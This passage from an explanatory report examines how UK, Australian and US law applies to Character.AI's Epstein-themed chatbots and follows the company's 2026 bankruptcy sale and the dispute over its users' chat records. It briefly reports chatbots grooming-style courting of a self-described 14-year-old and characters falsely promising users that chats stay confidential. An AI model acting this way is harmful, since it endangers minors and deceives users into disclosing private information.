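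The Act's rules on pornography don't cover the reply either. They require strong age checks where a service allows pornographic images or videos, but they exclude text-only material, and the reply isn't pornographic anyway. A broader category covers content that poses a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children, and a regulator could argue that grooming by chatbot belongs there. Ofcom is not known to have used it for that purpose.

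In February 2026 the British government said it would bring all AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. The announcement followed an outcry over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The change would matter most for chatbots that Ofcom could not previously regulate. It would have less effect on Character.AI, because Ofcom already considered such services covered, and it would not make the Epstein reply illegal.

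McGlynn and colleagues wanted Parliament to go further and apply all of the Act's duties to every chatbot. They also proposed a new offence of dangerous deployment, which a company or person would commit by releasing a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm, such as serious psychological harm to users. They compared it to dangerous driving, where prosecutors don't have to wait for a crash. This offence fits the Epstein conversation much better than the existing ones because it covers what the company did before the girl started chatting. A court would still have to decide which steps were reasonable, and a small developer might abandon a harmless project for fear of guessing wrong. McGlynn and colleagues would also give individuals a clear right to sue chatbot services for harm.

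### Australia's codes and standards

Australia's rules cover more of what the chatbot might write. Since 9 March 2026, codes have required AI companion services to keep children from age-inappropriate material, such as sexually explicit chats. Separate standards, already in force, deal with unlawful material. eSafety enforces both, and a court can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

Unlike the British rules on pornography, the Australian definition includes "high-impact text-based sexual content". The regulator's definition of child sexual exploitation also covers grooming, as well as text and AI-generated material that sexualises and exploits a child. A long chat in which an Epstein character courts a self-described 14-year-old could well fall within these definitions, though the single sentence about social constructs probably would not. A chat that became sexual might qualify even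 if the user was an adult, because the definition of unlawful material includes fictional descriptions of children.

eSafety can also require companies to explain how they meet the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations. These are not binding rules, but a company that ignores the regulator's questions can face a penalty. The questions seem to have had some effect. After receiving them, Chub AI withdrew from Australia, while Character.AI told the regulator about its new age checks and its restrictions on open-ended chat.

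| Law | Who enforces it | Largest penalty | Does it cover the Epstein conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law | The injured person, by suing | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The service, yes; the reply, probably not |
| New York's AI companion law | The state attorney general | $15,000 a day | The service, yes; the reply, probably not |
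| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | The service, yes; the reply is uncertain |
| Australia's codes and standards | eSafety, through the courts | A$49.5 million | Probably, if the chat sexualises the child |

The size of the fines is a poor guide to how much each law would have helped. Ofcom can impose by far the largest fines on a big company, but only for conduct the rule covers. Australia's codes had applied to AI companions for only four days when Futurism published its article on 13 March.

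### Imitating a dead offender

Imitating a dead criminal is generally lawful. In the United States and England, nobody can sue for defamation of a person who has died. Films, novels and comedy sketches about dead murderers are common, and their makers don't need permission from the murderers' estates.

Some American states let heirs control the commercial use of a dead person's name and likeness. California protects these rights for 70 years after death. New York's law covers only people who died after it took effect in May 2021, nearly two years after Epstein's death. Courts often apply the law of the place where the person lived when they died, which for Epstein was the US Virgin Islands, so his estate's claim would be uncertain at best. Even a valid claim would protect the commercial value of Epstein's name rather than the women he abused, who would have no say in whether the estate sued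 or granted a licence.

Relatives of ordinary people face similar obstacles. Meetali Jain, Garcia's lawyer, chatted with one of the characters based on Sewell Setzer and told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the voice was "eerily similar". When she mentioned that his family missed him, the character replied that it could help more people "in this consciousness". In this respect, the company's own rules protected the family more quickly than a lawsuit could have.

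Living people have more rights than the dead. Ghislaine Maxwell and the politicians in "Epstein Island Adventure" could sue for defamation if a character made false factual claims about them that readers would believe. That is difficult to prove when the scene is presented as role-play. A survivor could have a claim if a character identified her and invented sexual details about her, but no report describes an Epstein character doing so.

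### Whether any regulator acted

No regulator is known to have taken action over the Epstein characters specifically. eSafety sent its questions to Character.AI on 16 October 2025, six days before TBIJ published its article about "Bestie Epstein". The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, had demanded information from the company and six others that September. According to the Illinois Attorney General, several states began investigating after the 2024 lawsuit over Setzer's death and identified potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. These inquiries all concerned the whole service and began before the Epstein reports.

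The company could have ended a case about 20 characters by deleting them, so a broad inquiry is probably more useful. Press reports about individual characters can still become evidence. On 20 January 2025, a reporter emailed the company about a marketing message it had sent her, and within a year Kentucky cited the email in its case against the company as an example of failed safeguards. The message was very probably the one that invited Futurism's supposed 14-year-old back to a role-play with a user-made character about the Belgrade school shooting.

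## Bankruptcy and the sale of the platform with its chat records

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, seven months after Futurism published the "social construct" reply. Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. Character Technologies set out to sell all or nearly all of its assets, including the platform and the records of what people had said to its characters.

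The main cause appears to have been money. Harrison Dupré reports from the bankruptcy documents that the platform cost more to run than it brought in, and that the company also had significant legal fees. The company had not made a profit even after Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024. According to a Justice Department filing cited by Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, the service had 12 million active users a month, who typically spent two hours a day on it. Heavy use could add to the losses, because every reply uses computing power and most of the service was free.

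The lawsuits and state investigations probably made bankruptcy more attractive too. Someone who buys a company outside bankruptcy may inherit the claims against it, and nobody knew how large those claims would be. A bankruptcy court can let a buyer take the assets without most of the debts and claims. Nothing links the filing to the Epstein characters, which brought bad publicity but no known lawsuit.

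### How the sale works

In a court-supervised sale, the company usually first agrees terms with one bidder, called the stalking horse, whose offer sets the price others have to beat. If the company sells to someone else, the stalking horse may receive a break-up fee. Other bidders submit their offers by a deadline, and the company holds an auction and picks a winner. The judge then holds a hearing and decides whether to approve the sale. Creditors and regulators can object during the process.

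Character.AI offered its assets in two parts. Disney made the opening bid for the first part, $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology and for some of its legal claims. Their contract is dated 13 October, but the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* mentions an agreement on transitional services from 18 September, so the two companies had been negotiating before the bankruptcy.

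Disney did not bid for the platform. It had previously wanted its characters removed, according to Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026). The company warned in October that the platform would shut down if nobody bought it.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC emerged as a bidder for the platform on 14 November, offering $10 million in cash and agreeing to take over some of the company's liabilities, with a break-up fee of $350,000. Delaware's records showed that the bidder was one day old (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*). Its name is apparently a joke about how often the chatbots write that characters smirk and feel pangs of emotion.

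The company asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. It argued that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Judge Brendan Shannon approved the opening bid on condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

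### Who won, and for how much

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the app, the website, the brand and the AI models, and that Disney had won its licence and claims for the original $20 million. A third company, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs is not completed.

Reports of the platform's price differ. The company's announcement put the winning bid at "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration", while The News International reported $24.7 million in cash. Both figures can be right. As Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, explains, the larger one includes payment in forms other than cash. That part must be worth at least

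$32 million − $24.7 million = $7.3 million.

Neither source itemises the non-cash part of the final bid. It may consist largely of company liabilities the bidder agreed to take over, since the opening bid included some of these. The cash alone rose to almost two and a half times the opening offer.

Disney's $20 million is a separate payment. The two winning bids total a little over $52 million, about a twentieth of what investors thought the company was worth in 2023.

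### The dispute over users' chats

The records offered for sale came from more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and internet address, and possibly to other location data and a risk score, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). If a teenager told "Bestie Epstein" her age and her secrets in 2025, the company may still have that conversation, along with details that could identify her. Someone who wanted to exploit children could use such records to find those who had responded to flattery from a character that behaved like a groomer.

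Under American bankruptcy law, a company that has promised customers not to pass on their personal data can sell the data only if the sale is consistent with that promise or a court approves it. The court can approve the sale only after an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed, and only if there is no evidence that the sale would break other laws. How far this rule would restrict a sale of Character.AI's chat records therefore depended largely on the wording of its privacy policy.

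The company argued that the policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a summary by the website anoni.net. The states pointed to the policy's statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous". Many companies promise not to sell personal data but reserve the right to transfer it if the whole business is sold. These terms can be legally consistent, but a 14-year-old who has read the promise is unlikely to expect such a transfer.

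Some chatbots promised users confidentiality. The Justice Department's filing quotes one as writing, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised that what the user shared "stays just between you and me". A model wrote these promises, and they need not match the company's policy, but they may have persuaded people to write things they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

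The Justice Department's office asked for an ombudsman on 27 October. Three days later the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not insist. On 18 November the office gave notice that it had appointed Lucy Thomson. North Carolina's attorney general said her review covers any sale of accounts, chats or AI-related assets, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). She can advise the judge but can't block a sale. She had less than three weeks before the hearing.

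### What the states asked for and what they got

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia sent the court a notice with nine conditions for any buyer. The conditions included effective age checks and the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. The buyer would also have to train models on chats only as far as users had consented, and apply a user's refusal of targeted advertising to the whole account instead of a single device. The condition on removing characters covered those posing as professionals, so it would not have removed an Epstein character.

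The company's template contract for buyers of the platform, filed on 5 November, contained none of the nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Smirks and Pangs signed a fuller version on 16 November. In that version, the company made statements about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these lapse when the sale closes, and the buyer took on no privacy or safety duties that would apply afterwards (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

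A larger coalition of 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, then objected to the sale. They warned that the buyer could resell the data and ignore requests to delete it. They also complained that the company had told bidders, but not the court, about its safety failures and legal risks. They asked the judge to reject the terms, the bidder and its break-up fee, and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. The states objected separately to Disney's licence (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

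After the auction, the company replied that the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that the data would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or any data associated with them.

The first point is reasonable, since a user who has spent two years on a story would not want to lose it when the platform changes owners. But a buyer that receives the data to run the service can also use it to train models or target advertising, and the November contract did not prohibit those uses. The promise about under-18 accounts is a real concession.

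| What the states wanted | Position after the auction |
|---|---|
| An independent privacy review | Granted in November |
| Children's chats left out of the sale | Partly met: the company says under-18 accounts will not transfer |
| Other sensitive chats left out | Not met: adults' chat histories transfer with the platform |
| Models trained on such chats left out | No exclusion announced |
| Consent-based limits on training with chats | No specific commitment announced |
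| Effective age checks | Only a general promise to maintain safety standards |
| Removal of characters posing as professionals | No specific commitment announced |
| Advertising opt-outs that cover the whole account | No specific commitment announced |
| A different lead bidder | Not met: Smirks and Pangs won |

The judge could still add some of these conditions to the order that approves the sale.

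### Children's chats that may still change hands

The exclusion protects a child only if the company identifies that child as under 18. If it relies on declared ages, the buyer will receive the chats of every minor who claimed to be an adult. As a hypothetical example, if 70% of minors gave their real age, the 2.1 million registered minors would imply a total of 3 million, and the buyer would receive the chats of the other 900,000. This group would include minors who used a false date of birth to reach an Epstein character after the ban. The company could reduce the number by also excluding accounts that its software had identified as belonging to minors, but it has not said whether it will.

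The company's announcement may also leave out users who have turned 18 since they wrote their chats. It refers to the accounts of "under-18 users", which could mean users who are under 18 when the sale closes. Anyone in the March 2025 count of 2.1 million who was then older than about 16 years and three months will be an adult by the middle of December 2026. The states' objection covers chats that people wrote as minors, however old they are now, so its wording would protect a user who talked to "Bestie Epstein" at 17, while the company's might not.

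The company has disclosed that it trains its models on users' interactions, and Jones points out that deleting a chat does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The states asked the judge to exclude not only the sensitive data but also models trained on it. They cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy such models. In 2022, for example, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built with data from children under 13 who had used its Kurbo app.

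Applying that remedy here would be costly, because a buyer of the platform needs a model to write the characters' replies. But the service could continue, because several of Character.AI's models are adapted from open ones, and a buyer could in principle adapt the open models again without using the children's chats.

The company also has not said what it will do with the remaining records. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy, but it might destroy the best evidence of what Epstein characters wrote to real minors before the ban. Kentucky's case against the company is still open, so keeping a sealed copy that only investigators could use, under court supervision, would be better than selling the records or deleting them immediately.

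### The buyer's promises and the moderators

Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain "the high safety and privacy standards that Character.ai has upheld". The promise, which appears in the seller's announcement, includes no staffing figures, deadlines or rules. Character.AI repeatedly removed Epstein characters only after reporters had found them, so a buyer could meet the same standards and still leave another character like "Jeffrey Epste1n" online until the press reported it.

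Neither company has announced who will moderate the characters. Disney has said that it will hire most of Character.AI's workforce, according to Harrison Dupré. The November contract required Smirks and Pangs to hire only Character.AI's top lawyer, according to the Illinois Attorney General. The buyer may still hire moderators or rely on contractors, as Character.AI largely did. But it could take over the library of characters with almost nobody who knows how the old team handled it.

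Software would not fill that gap for long, because someone has to keep the blocklists up to date and act on complaints.

The company says that users will keep their characters, so any Epstein character still on the site when the sale closes will probably transfer with the rest. The November contract requires a court order freeing the buyer from liability for "any user interactions" before the closing date. If the judge grants it, a family whose child was harmed by a chat in March 2026 could not sue the new owner and would have to claim against the bankrupt company, alongside its other creditors. The order would not cover the character's messages after closing, so the buyer has good reason to search the library for names like Epstein's before it takes over.

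### The approval hearing

As of 6 December, the court had not approved either deal. Judge Shannon was due to hear both on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around 31 December.

The judge can approve the sale of the platform, with or without conditions, or refuse it. Under the November contract, the judge's order must not impose obligations that the buyer has not accepted, so strict conditions might allow Smirks and Pangs to withdraw. That risk seems modest, because the buyer evidently wants the platform, having more than doubled its cash offer, and Immersive Holdings is the backup. If both withdrew and nobody else came forward, the platform could close. Every Epstein character would then go offline, but the bankrupt company would still hold the chat records and need the court to decide what to do with them.
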